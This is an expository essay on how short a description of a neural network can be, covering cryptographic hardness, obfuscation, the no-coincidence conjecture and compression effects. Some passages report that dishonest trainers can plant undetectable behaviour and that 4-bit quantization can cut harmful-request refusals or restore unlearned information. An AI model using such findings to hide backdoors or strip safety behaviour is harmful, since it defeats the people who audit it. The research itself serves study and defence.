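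Parts of a large model may still work like short programs. Huang and colleagues recovered a program for copying a string without repeated symbols. It finds the previous occurrence of the current symbol and outputs the symbol that followed it. Other researchers have found attention heads in real language models that do the same thing. A decompiler might be able to extract such a part, but the resulting code would describe only the predictions that depend on that part and would put no limit on the complexity of the rest of the model.

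## Can a function be simple while no one can find its short description?

Compression, distillation and decompiling are ways of looking for a short description. When they fail, either no short description exists or the method missed it. If a standard cryptographic assumption holds, some functions have very short programs that no efficient method can find.

The assumption is that one-way functions exist. These can be computed efficiently but are hard to reverse. A computation is efficient if its running time grows at most like a fixed power of the input length. For example, a computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly, but nobody knows a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product.

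### Weights from a secret seed

A cryptographic pseudorandom generator expands a short seed into a long string that any efficient test can distinguish from truly random bits with at most a negligible advantage. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby showed in 1999 how to build one from any one-way function. JAX, a software library for training networks, generates random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key, as Finzi and colleagues describe in their work on epiplexity.

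A file compressor can be used to test for randomness. It shrinks fewer than one in 2¹⁰⁰ truly random strings by more than 100 bits, by the counting argument. If it shrank even 1% of the generator's outputs by that much, checking how much a string shrank would help distinguish those outputs from random strings. No efficient test can do this, so an efficient compressor must fail to shrink almost all of the outputs by more than 100 bits, although each has a description only slightly longer than the seed.

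The same is true after training. Training is an efficient procedure, so if pseudorandom and truly random starting weights led to noticeably different results, training would be an efficient way to tell them apart, which pseudorandomness rules out. The trained networks therefore have the same typical accuracy and compressed size, but K(w) can be far larger when the starting weights are truly random.

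### A random-looking table with a short program

A pseudorandom function turns a short key into a table of answers that looks random, just as a pseudorandom generator turns a short seed into a longer string that looks random. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali built such a function in 1984 from a generator that doubles the length of its seed. Given a secret 128-bit key, the function expands it to 256 bits and keeps the left half if the first input bit is 0, or the right half if it is 1. It expands that half and repeats the choice for each further input bit, then outputs the first bit of the final half.

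With 128-bit inputs, the full table has 2¹²⁸ answers, but computing any one of them takes only 128 expansions. Someone without the key can ask for as many answers as they have time for and still do no better than guessing on the next one.

A neural network can compute this function, because each logic gate takes only a few ReLUs. K(f) is at most 128 bits plus a page of code. But a student trained on the network's outputs would get about half of all new inputs wrong, and a compressor would find no pattern in the answers. So when structure is hidden in this way, failing to compress a function is not evidence that it is complex.

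### How hard is it to find the shortest program?

Zimand (2024), in *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression*, proved that one-way functions exist if and only if nearly optimal compression is hard on average for some efficient random source. His source outputs, with equal probability, either n random bits or n bits from a pseudorandom generator whose seed has at most n^(1/3) bits. For n = 1,000,000, the seed has at most 100 bits, so each pseudorandom string can be described in little more than 100 bits plus the generator's code, while nearly all the random strings need close to a million bits. A nearly optimal compressor would therefore distinguish the two kinds of string, which no efficient test can do.

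If one-way functions don't exist, an efficient algorithm can estimate how likely an efficient random source was to produce a given string x. For most strings from the source, K(x) is close to −log₂ of that probability. Bauwens and Zimand had already shown that an efficient compressor needs only a good estimate of K(x). Training with a random seed is an efficient random source, so without one-way functions, some efficient program could compress most trained weight files almost to their true complexity, at least for infinitely many file sizes.

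Cryptographers have found an even closer link for time-bounded complexity. Let Kᵗ(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t is a fixed polynomial in the length of x. Unlike K, Kᵗ is computable, because we can run every short enough program for t steps. But for a 100-bit string that could mean trying around 2¹⁰⁰ programs.

*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) proves that one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is mildly hard to compute on average. "Mildly hard" means, for example, that every efficient algorithm gets Kᵗ wrong for at least a 1/n³ fraction of n-bit strings. Kᵗ is still easy to approximate for most strings, since guessing 1,000 for every 1,000-bit string is off by more than about 20 bits for only around one string in a million.

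To build a one-way function from the hardness of Kᵗ, Liu and Pass use a function that takes a number ℓ and a string, runs the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for t steps, and outputs ℓ together with the result x. Reversing it means finding an ℓ-bit program that prints x within t steps. Anyone who could do that could try ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the first ℓ that worked would be Kᵗ(x).

If the reversal method rarely fails on the outputs of random programs, it also rarely fails on random strings. Every n-bit string has a program at most a constant number of bits longer than the string itself, so running random programs produces each string at least about 1/n times as often as a uniform draw would, up to a constant factor.

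For the converse, Liu and Pass use the fact that pseudorandom strings have low Kᵗ and random ones almost always have high Kᵗ, so an algorithm for Kᵗ could tell them apart and break the pseudorandom generator. But an algorithm that rarely errs could still be wrong on every pseudorandom string. For example, a generator that turns 100-bit seeds into 1,000-bit strings can produce at most one in 2⁹⁰⁰ of all 1,000-bit strings. Liu and Pass therefore construct a generator whose output is only a few bits longer than its seed and preserves nearly all the seed's randomness. Its outputs are common enough that the algorithm must get many of them right.

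### How safe is the assumption?

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would show that P ≠ NP, which was still an open problem in December 2026 according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity. Proving that no efficient algorithm can decide whether Kᵗ(x) is below a given limit would also show that P ≠ NP, because a short program is easy to check once found (*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026)).

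Assumptions of this kind can fail. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a proof in October 2026 that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerned how long it takes to find values that make a logical formula true. The new algorithm is still slower than any polynomial-time algorithm, so it does not rule out one-way functions.

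It does remove support for some results about how hard it is to find short descriptions. As *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026) explains, researchers had relied on this hypothesis to show that finding the smallest logical formula for a given table of answers is hard. Proving that finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard was still an open problem in July 2026.

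More is known about conditional complexity, where the program gets a second string as extra input, as in K(labels | images). *On One-way Functions from NP-Complete Problems* (Liu and Pass, 2021) shows that computing its time-bounded version is NP-complete, like the problem of bounding a network's proximate rank. One-way functions require hardness on average, whereas NP-completeness concerns only the hardest cases. Liu and Pass also proved that the average-case hardness of this problem is again equivalent to the existence of one-way functions.

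### A long program that doesn't reveal a shorter one

An obfuscator rewrites a program without changing what it computes. With an indistinguishability obfuscator, if two circuits have the same size and give the same output for every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) constructs such an obfuscator from four long-studied assumptions. Earlier constructions relied on new assumptions, several of which other researchers had broken.

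Suppose two circuits compute f, one with 1,000 gates and the other with a million. We add 999,000 useless gates to the small circuit and obfuscate both. The results look alike, so we can't tell which circuit each came from. A method that recovers the 1,000-gate circuit from the obfuscated padded circuit must therefore also recover it from the obfuscated million-gate circuit. Anyone with that method could simplify the original million-gate circuit by obfuscating it and then applying the method.

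Recovering the short program is thus at least as hard as simplifying the long one, which may or may not be hard. For example, if f just counts the ones in its input, a few queries are enough to guess the rule, so obfuscation hides nothing important.

Neural networks are also circuits, so the same applies to their weights. If the obfuscator generates its random choices from a short seed, the obfuscated version of the short program has small K(w) and K(f), even though its weight file may be huge.

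### Must surprising behaviour have a reason?

A network's weights may look random even though its behaviour is very unlikely for a random network. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that every outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that looks for explanations of what neural networks do, turned this into a precise conjecture. Neyman, a researcher there, presented it in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

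The conjecture is about reversible circuits, in which every gate has an inverse, so different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

For n = 20, there are 2⁴⁰ inputs that end in 20 zeros, and a random function has a 2⁻²⁰ chance of mapping each one to an output that also ends in 20 zeros. We would expect about a million such cases, and the probability of having none, which is property P, is around e^(−1,048,576), or one in 10^455,000. Neyman suggests random circuits with n² layers of n three-bit gates, and there are at most about 10^70,000 of these for n = 20. By this estimate, none of them should have property P by chance. Yet some do, such as the circuit that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones.

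The conjecture says that there is an efficient verifier V, which receives a circuit and an advice string of polynomial length, such that:

- if C has property P, some advice string makes V accept C
- for 99% of random circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

The advice describes structure that could explain the property, but it need not prove that the property holds. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the others has the property by chance about 37% of the time, so V may have to accept such circuits without determining which ones have it. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that there is always a short proof when a search problem has no solution. Most complexity theorists think that claim is false.

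A circuit with property P that is generated from a short secret seed isn't a counterexample, because the seed and the generator's code can be the advice, which V can use to regenerate the circuit and compare. Hardly any random circuits have such a short description. A counterexample would therefore need a circuit that has the property but no shorter description that runs quickly. When the property is rare, a shorter description that runs slowly is easy to give, because a program can test every circuit on every input, list the ones that have the property, and print the one at a given position.

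Trained networks also get a far lower loss than random weights would, and random weights would be extremely unlikely to match it. If the principle extends to trained networks, their weights contain a checkable reason for the low loss. That reason may be as long as the weights themselves, and the conjecture doesn't imply that anyone can find it.

There is little evidence on whether the conjecture is true. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC researchers report that small circuits with property P had obvious structure, but also that many theoretical computer scientists expect the conjecture to be false. One commenter objected that most true statements about simple programs have no explanation shorter than running the program. ARC replied that most of these statements aren't surprising, whereas property P is too unlikely to occur by chance in any circuit.

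Disproving the conjecture would be hard. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* points out that a disproof would imply NP ≠ coNP, and therefore P ≠ NP. Neyman suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it.

### Random networks as a baseline

We need to know how random networks behave before we can call a network's behaviour a coincidence. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) studies very wide networks with random weights, scaled so that signals keep the same size from layer to layer. Using an approximation for large widths, it shows that different inputs give nearly independent outputs exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has an average value of zero for inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution.

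Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU doesn't. Successive ReLU layers raise the correlation between two uncorrelated inputs from 0 to 0.32, 0.49, 0.60 and eventually almost 1, so a deep network treats all inputs nearly alike. Subtracting 0.40 from ReLU's output makes its average zero. A correlation of 0.5 then falls to 0.43, 0.36, 0.29 and eventually almost 0.

Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. A network has the property they use if none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an output with all n numbers negative. This property is meant to be rare, but it isn't. Each input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an all-negative output, so a random network has one such input on average. If the outputs behave independently, about 37% of random networks have none. The verifier would have to accept all of these, so it could not also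 reject 99% of random networks, as the conjecture requires.

Requiring only half the outputs to be negative would probably fix the statement, because the expected number of such inputs would then be 2^(n/2). Another weakness is that Dunbar and Aaronson can show only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small, whereas for random reversible circuits it is exponentially small. They take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

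### Structure that a limited observer can use

Finzi and colleagues define structure by what an observer with limited computing time can use. For a random source X, consider every program P that assigns probabilities to outcomes within a time limit T. Let P* be the one that minimizes

|P| + E[−log₂ P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits. This is a two-part code with a time limit. The epiplexity of X is the length of P*, and its time-bounded entropy is the expected number of bits for the data given P*. The table shows roughly what this gives for sources that output a million bits, with a polynomial time limit.

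| Source | Ordinary entropy | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin tosses | 1,000,000 | small constant | 1,000,000 |
| 0101... or 1010..., equally likely | 1 | small constant | 1 |
| Generator with a random 256-bit seed | 256 | small constant | 1,000,000 |

Finzi and colleagues prove that the last row holds for any secure generator, up to a negligible correction. An observer without the seed sees the output as noise with nothing to learn, even though its Kᵗ is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator's code.

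The definition limits how long P* may run, but not how long it takes to find. Suppose a dataset contains a million inputs and the outputs of a pseudorandom function with a fixed 128-bit key. The best program contains the key and predicts every output, so the epiplexity of the outputs given the inputs is 128 bits plus some code, and their time-bounded entropy is almost zero. No efficient training procedure could find that program from the data. Finzi and colleagues mention that the definition could instead allow only models that a particular training procedure can reach, which is closer to what their experiments measure.

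With a time limit, the order of prediction also matters. It is easy to predict the product of two primes after seeing the primes, but hard to predict the primes after seeing the product. Finzi and colleagues tested this with eight steps of the cellular automaton rule 30. Transformers learned to predict the final row from the first almost perfectly, but their predictions in the other direction stayed worse than the theoretical optimum. With 48 steps, training had made no progress even in the forward direction, although the program is just as short.

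In chess, models that saw the final position before the moves had both a higher loss and a higher estimated epiplexity than models that saw the moves first. Inferring how a game reached a position seems to require learning more about chess.

So far, the theory guarantees very little structure. Assuming one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that some sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as log n, where n is the number of bits. For a million bits, log₂ n is only about 20.

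### Would ordinary training hide structure?

The cryptographic examples all depend on someone choosing a secret. Cryptographers have shown that a dishonest trainer could plant behaviour in a network that no efficient test would detect, but ordinary training has no such adversary. It also can't learn a pseudorandom function from examples, since that would break the function's security. Training is an efficient procedure, so any function it learns from data can be found efficiently. But the weights it finds may be much longer than the function's shortest program.

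Someone who watches the training run has more information than someone who sees only the final weights. In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, Neyman conjectures that for every training algorithm there is an explaining algorithm that takes about as long and builds up an explanation while the weights develop. The explanation would have to make it possible to estimate the network's average output at least as well as by running the network on random inputs. It could be as long as the weights and impossible for people to read.

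In *Returning to ARC*, the executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He gives less than a 50% chance that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon itself. Small networks give some reason for doubt, such as those in ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters. ARC more or less fully explained the smallest, which have up to 32 parameters, but failed with larger ones, such as a model with 432. The failure may only mean that the methods are still immature.

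Ordinary training can produce a network that memorises data with a short description but hides that description. Suppose the training text contains 10,000 numbers of 32 bits each from a cryptographically secure pseudorandom generator, but not the seed. For the network, these are effectively 320,000 random bits, and memorising them takes about 89,000 parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter. The shortest program for the network's function could replace the memorised numbers with the seed and a few lines of code, but no efficient method could recover the seed from the weights.

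## How does the description length depend on the inputs?

K(f) covers every possible input, including inputs that will never occur. An image classifier also assigns a class to every picture of random static, and an exact description has to reproduce those answers too. To leave them out, we can choose a probability distribution D over inputs and a tolerance ε, and look for the simplest function g that rarely disagrees with f:

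K_ε(f; D) = min { K(g) : P(g(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε for x drawn from D }.

When ε = 0 and D gives every input some probability, the description length is K(f). A larger ε allows more functions g, so the length falls or stays the same. Restricting D to fewer inputs has the same effect when ε = 0. When ε is positive, restricting D can also raise the length, because disagreements on the remaining inputs become more probable.

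### A rule with 1,000 exceptions

Suppose a function f takes 64-bit inputs and outputs the first bit, except on 1,000 randomly chosen inputs, where it outputs the opposite. The rule is one line of code. Listing the exceptions takes log₂ of the number of ways to choose 1,000 inputs from 2⁶⁴, which is about 64,000 − 8,529 = 55,471 bits. By the counting argument, the exceptions almost certainly have no description much shorter than this.

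If all inputs are equally likely, the exceptions have a total probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the rule alone is good enough, so the exceptions add nothing to the description length.

Now suppose that half of the inputs come from the 1,000 exceptions and the other half are uniform. The rule alone is wrong half the time. Each exception has a probability of 1/2,000, so g must get every one right. But g may flip the answer for one ordinary input in 500,000. It therefore needs only a test that all the exceptions and few other inputs pass, which takes log₂ 500,000 ≈ 19 bits per exception. Each halving of ε adds another bit per exception, until g has to identify the exceptions exactly.

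| Inputs | ε | Extra bits for the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 55,471 |
| Uniform | 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| Half exceptions, half uniform | 10⁻⁶ | about 19,000 |
| Half exceptions, half uniform | 0 | 55,471 |
| Exceptions only | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, "output the opposite of the first bit" is always right.

The description can also rely on D. In the half-and-half case, a program that can look up each input's probability under D can flip the answer whenever that probability exceeds one in a million. This computes f exactly, and the program needs no list of inputs because D already contains it. K(f | D) is therefore tiny, because the decoder is given D, while K_0(f; D), which uses D only to judge the result, is over 55,000 bits. De Rooij and Vitányi, in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, call extra information given to the decoder side information. The 21 kB description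 of a network trained on random labels relied on 154 MB of images as side information, which the 21 kB did not include.

### Rate and distortion

Rate-distortion theory, founded by Claude Shannon, describes the trade-off between length and error. It gives the fewest bits per symbol needed to reproduce the output of a random source with a given average error, called the distortion. Numbers drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ² need ½ log₂(σ²/δ) bits per number if the allowed average squared error is δ, so each extra bit per number reduces the error by a factor of four.

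*Rate Distortion For Model Compression* (2018) extends rate-distortion theory from data to a network's weights. An error in a weight matters only if it changes the output, so *An Information-Theoretic Justification for Model Pruning* (2021) defines weight distortion to reflect the change in the network's outputs. The rate in this work is still measured in bits per weight and is not the function's description length.

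In *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, Vereshchagin and Vitányi define rate distortion for a single string x, without assuming a random source. The rate at distortion δ is the lowest complexity of any y within distance δ of x. A yes-or-no function on 64-bit inputs can be written as a string of 2⁶⁴ answers. If the inputs are uniformly distributed and distance is the share of answers that differ, the rate at distortion ε equals K_ε(f; D) up to a constant.

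The curve can fall gradually or all at once. A table of a million random binary answers takes a million bits to describe exactly, about 531,000 if 10% of the answers can be wrong, and about 189,000 if 25% can be. At 50% it takes almost none, because either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time. For the rule with exceptions, the curve drops to almost nothing at ε = 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that individual strings can have curves of nearly any shape, whereas Shannon's theory gives one curve for the whole source. DeMoss and colleagues used compressed files to approximate such a curve for their grokking networks, measuring distortion as the change in training loss.

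### Exact compression for a limited region

With ε = 0, only the set of possible inputs matters, and restricting it can make parts of a network unnecessary. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, shrink ReLU networks without changing the output for any input in a chosen region. For each unit, their algorithm finds bounds on the value that reaches the ReLU anywhere in the region. A unit that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3) shows how the result depends on the region:

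| Range of x₁ and x₂ | Value before the ReLU | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −3 to −1 | always off, so the algorithm deletes the unit |
| 0 to 2 | −3 to 1 | sometimes on, so the unit stays |
| 2 to 3 | 1 to 3 | always on, so the unit is linear |

The algorithm can merge linear units when one unit's incoming weights are a combination of the others'. If every unit in a layer is always on, it can absorb the whole layer into the next one.

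Serra and colleagues tried this on small networks trained on MNIST, taking the region to be all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. They could remove nothing from networks trained without an L1 penalty. With the penalty that gave the best accuracy, the networks shrank by 8–15%. A stronger penalty raised this to up to 31% but lowered accuracy by 1 to 1.8 percentage points. All the reductions came from removing units that were always off.

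Nearly every image in that region is random noise, so a region that fits real digits more closely should allow more compression. In a region so small that no unit switches on or off, a network with two layers of 100 units computes a linear function, and 7,850 numbers can replace its 89,610 parameters. Serra and colleagues expect whole layers to disappear only in very small regions. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) uses a faster version of the method to remove up to 56% of the connections from CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with an L1 penalty that didn't reduce accuracy.

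### Keeping the average

Most pruning and quantization methods don't guarantee how closely the compressed network will match the original on any individual input. Engineers tune them on a small sample of calibration data and judge the result by average loss or accuracy. The compressed file therefore describes the original function to within some error on data similar to that sample.

A typical calibration set has 128 passages of 512 tokens, or 65,536 tokens. If a behaviour matters once in a million tokens, it has a 94% chance of never appearing in the sample. Even if compression raises the loss on those rare tokens by 10 nats, the average loss rises by only 0.00001 nats.

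Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, were among the first to examine how pruning affects accuracy on individual classes. They trained 30 ImageNet networks at each level of pruning and compared them with 30 unpruned ones. Removing half the weights lowered overall accuracy from 76.7% to 75.9%, but 170 of the 1,000 classes gained or lost significantly more than the average. With 90% of the weights removed, overall accuracy was 72.6%, and 637 classes had shifted. Some of these shifts are due to chance, since at the 5% significance level they used, about 50 classes would appear to shift even if pruning had no real effect. Storing the weights at 16 bits instead of 32 produced 58 such shifts.

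At 90% pruning, the most common prediction changed for 10.3% of the test images. Even the unpruned networks got only 40% of these images right, and people judged that 20% of them had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the other images. Pruning also reduced accuracy more on unusual inputs. At the same pruning level, accuracy fell by about 5% in relative terms on normal test images, but by 40% on images with one kind of added noise.

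### Equal accuracy, different answers

Quantizing a language model can also change many of its answers while barely changing its accuracy. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared six quantization methods. Accuracy changed by at most about 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much two models with the same accuracy can differ in which questions they get right. If both models have accuracy α, the share of questions that both get right can be anywhere from max(0, 2α − 1) to α. At 75% accuracy, that is 50% to 75%, and at the low end of that range, only one model is right on half of all questions.

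The two kinds of change tend to cancel because models are less confident in their wrong answers. When Dutta and colleagues quantized a 70-billion-weight model to 4 bits, 5% of its right answers and 13% of its wrong ones changed on a test of general knowledge. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) found that changes were also concentrated on close decisions in reward models, which score other models' answers. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, 89–100% of the changed decisions had an original margin of at most twice the typical quantization noise.

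Even very mild compression changes some of a model's outputs. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model stored at 5.7 bits per weight whose most likely next token matched the original's more than 96% of the time. If the match rate were exactly 96% and mismatches were independent, all the tokens in a 100-token answer would match only about 2% of the time.

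### Where the changes fall

Rare words fit the pattern of the exceptions example. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested 27 quantized models on 429 rare English words. At about 2.6 bits per weight, models with fewer than 2 billion weights gave 20–67% fewer correct definitions, excluding builds that stopped working altogether. The drop was smaller for common words. One model defined "dirge" correctly at 16 bits. At 2.6 bits, it called the word unrecognised but still used it in fluent, meaningless sentences. Most models with more than 3 billion weights kept their definitions.

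The average loss was a poor predictor of how many definitions a model lost. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, rose by 45% in one model and 48% in another, but the first lost 3.6% of its definitions and the second lost 43.6%.

Rarity alone doesn't predict which facts a model will lose when it is compressed. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 or 9 billion weights. Even after mild compression, the models failed 22–35% of the factual questions they had answered correctly before. They lost a larger share of their correct answers about popular subjects than about obscure ones. Singh and colleagues see no contradiction, because the models were larger and the popularity of a subject is different from the frequency of a word.

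Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, found that 8-bit quantization was nearly harmless, while losses at 4 bits grew with the length of the input. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, the average drop reached 23%. A Llama model with 70 billion weights had the worst drop, 59%, but a Qwen model of similar size got slightly better under the same method. Quantization also hurt the models' ability to find facts in long texts more in other languages than in English. But the rarest cases again weren't hit hardest, as widely used languages lost 14% with one 4-bit method and less common ones lost 8.4%.

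The calibration data partly determine what a model retains after compression. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) reports that a mixture of languages gave lower perplexity than the other calibration sets tested, and that including rare tokens reduced the damage from compression, though the improvement was modest.

Quantization can change a model's safety behaviour while its text remains good. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and quantization. In nine, a text-quality score improved or fell by no more than two points, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine involved GPTQ or AWQ, common 4-bit methods that use calibration data. A different 4-bit format changed refusals by less than three points.

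*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) argues that quantizers can lose particular behaviours because they minimize the error in reconstructing the original model, which gives no signal to protect those behaviours. It also cites Zhang and colleagues, who found that quantizing models trained to forget sensitive information restored up to 83% of that information. The training probably moved many weights by less than a rounding step, so rounding erased those changes.

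In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) found that 4-bit rounding made one small chat model more willing to comply with harmful requests in one test and another model less willing in a different test. Shuffling the rounding errors among the weights preserved their size but nearly eliminated the average effect. Scaling the original errors up or down changed the effect roughly in proportion, and reversing their signs reversed it. Two files with the same number of bits per weight can therefore encode functions that differ from the original in opposite ways. Kaya also found that 8-bit versions changed the verdict on some individual requests without changing the overall compliance rate, so a changed answer alone doesn't indicate damage.

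### Labels, probabilities or logits?

The definition of K_ε(f; D) counts how many answers differ, which suits a classifier. For a language model, we could instead compare next-token probabilities, or the logits, which are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Exact agreement on logits implies exact agreement on probabilities, which implies agreement on the top choice. The shortest exact description can therefore only stay the same or get shorter as we move from logits to probabilities to the top choice.

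Two common distances between probabilities are the KL divergence and the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. In this example, a model chooses among three tokens:

| Original | Compressed | Total variation | KL (bits) | Top choice changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.008 | yes |
| 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.027 | no |
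| any | same, with 3 added to every logit | 0 | 0 | no |

KL is more than three times as large in the second row, although the decision stays the same. Total variation can't separate the first two rows either, but it tracks changed decisions well on average. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measured 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The ratio of the share of changed top choices to the total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. The share of changed choices grew roughly with the square root of KL, but the conversion factor varied fourfold across models and texts.

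The square root arises because doubling a small disturbance doubles the shift in the gap between the top two tokens but quadruples the KL divergence. Halving the number of changed decisions therefore requires a KL divergence about four times smaller.

KL is still the right distance for coding, since it gives the extra bits per token from replacing the original model with the compressed one. Total variation is better for estimating how many decisions will change. Logits matter only if another program uses them. Averaging any of these distances over D still gives little weight to rare inputs.

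### One complexity or two?

Two networks f and h can behave alike on D and differently elsewhere. K(f) and K(h) may then be far apart, but their approximate description lengths are closely linked. If the networks disagree on a share η of inputs from D, any function within ε of f is within ε + η of h, so

K_(ε+η)(h; D) ≤ K_ε(f; D).

The same holds with f and h swapped. It also holds for total variation, but not for KL, which doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

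Whether the difference matters depends on the inputs the networks will receive. If a new distribution makes no input more than r times as likely as D does, the disagreement grows by at most a factor of r, as in Hsu and colleagues' bound for distillation. In the exceptions example, switching from uniform inputs to the half-and-half mixture makes each exception about 9 × 10¹⁵ times as likely, which raises the disagreement from 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 50%.

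Sometimes no finite r exists. Two programs can give the correct parity for every string in a training set but different answers for longer strings that could not have appeared in it. Compression bounds hold only for the training distribution, so they don't cover those longer strings either. An attacker who searches for inputs on which the compressed network fails isn't sampling from D, so a small average disagreement doesn't protect against this attack.
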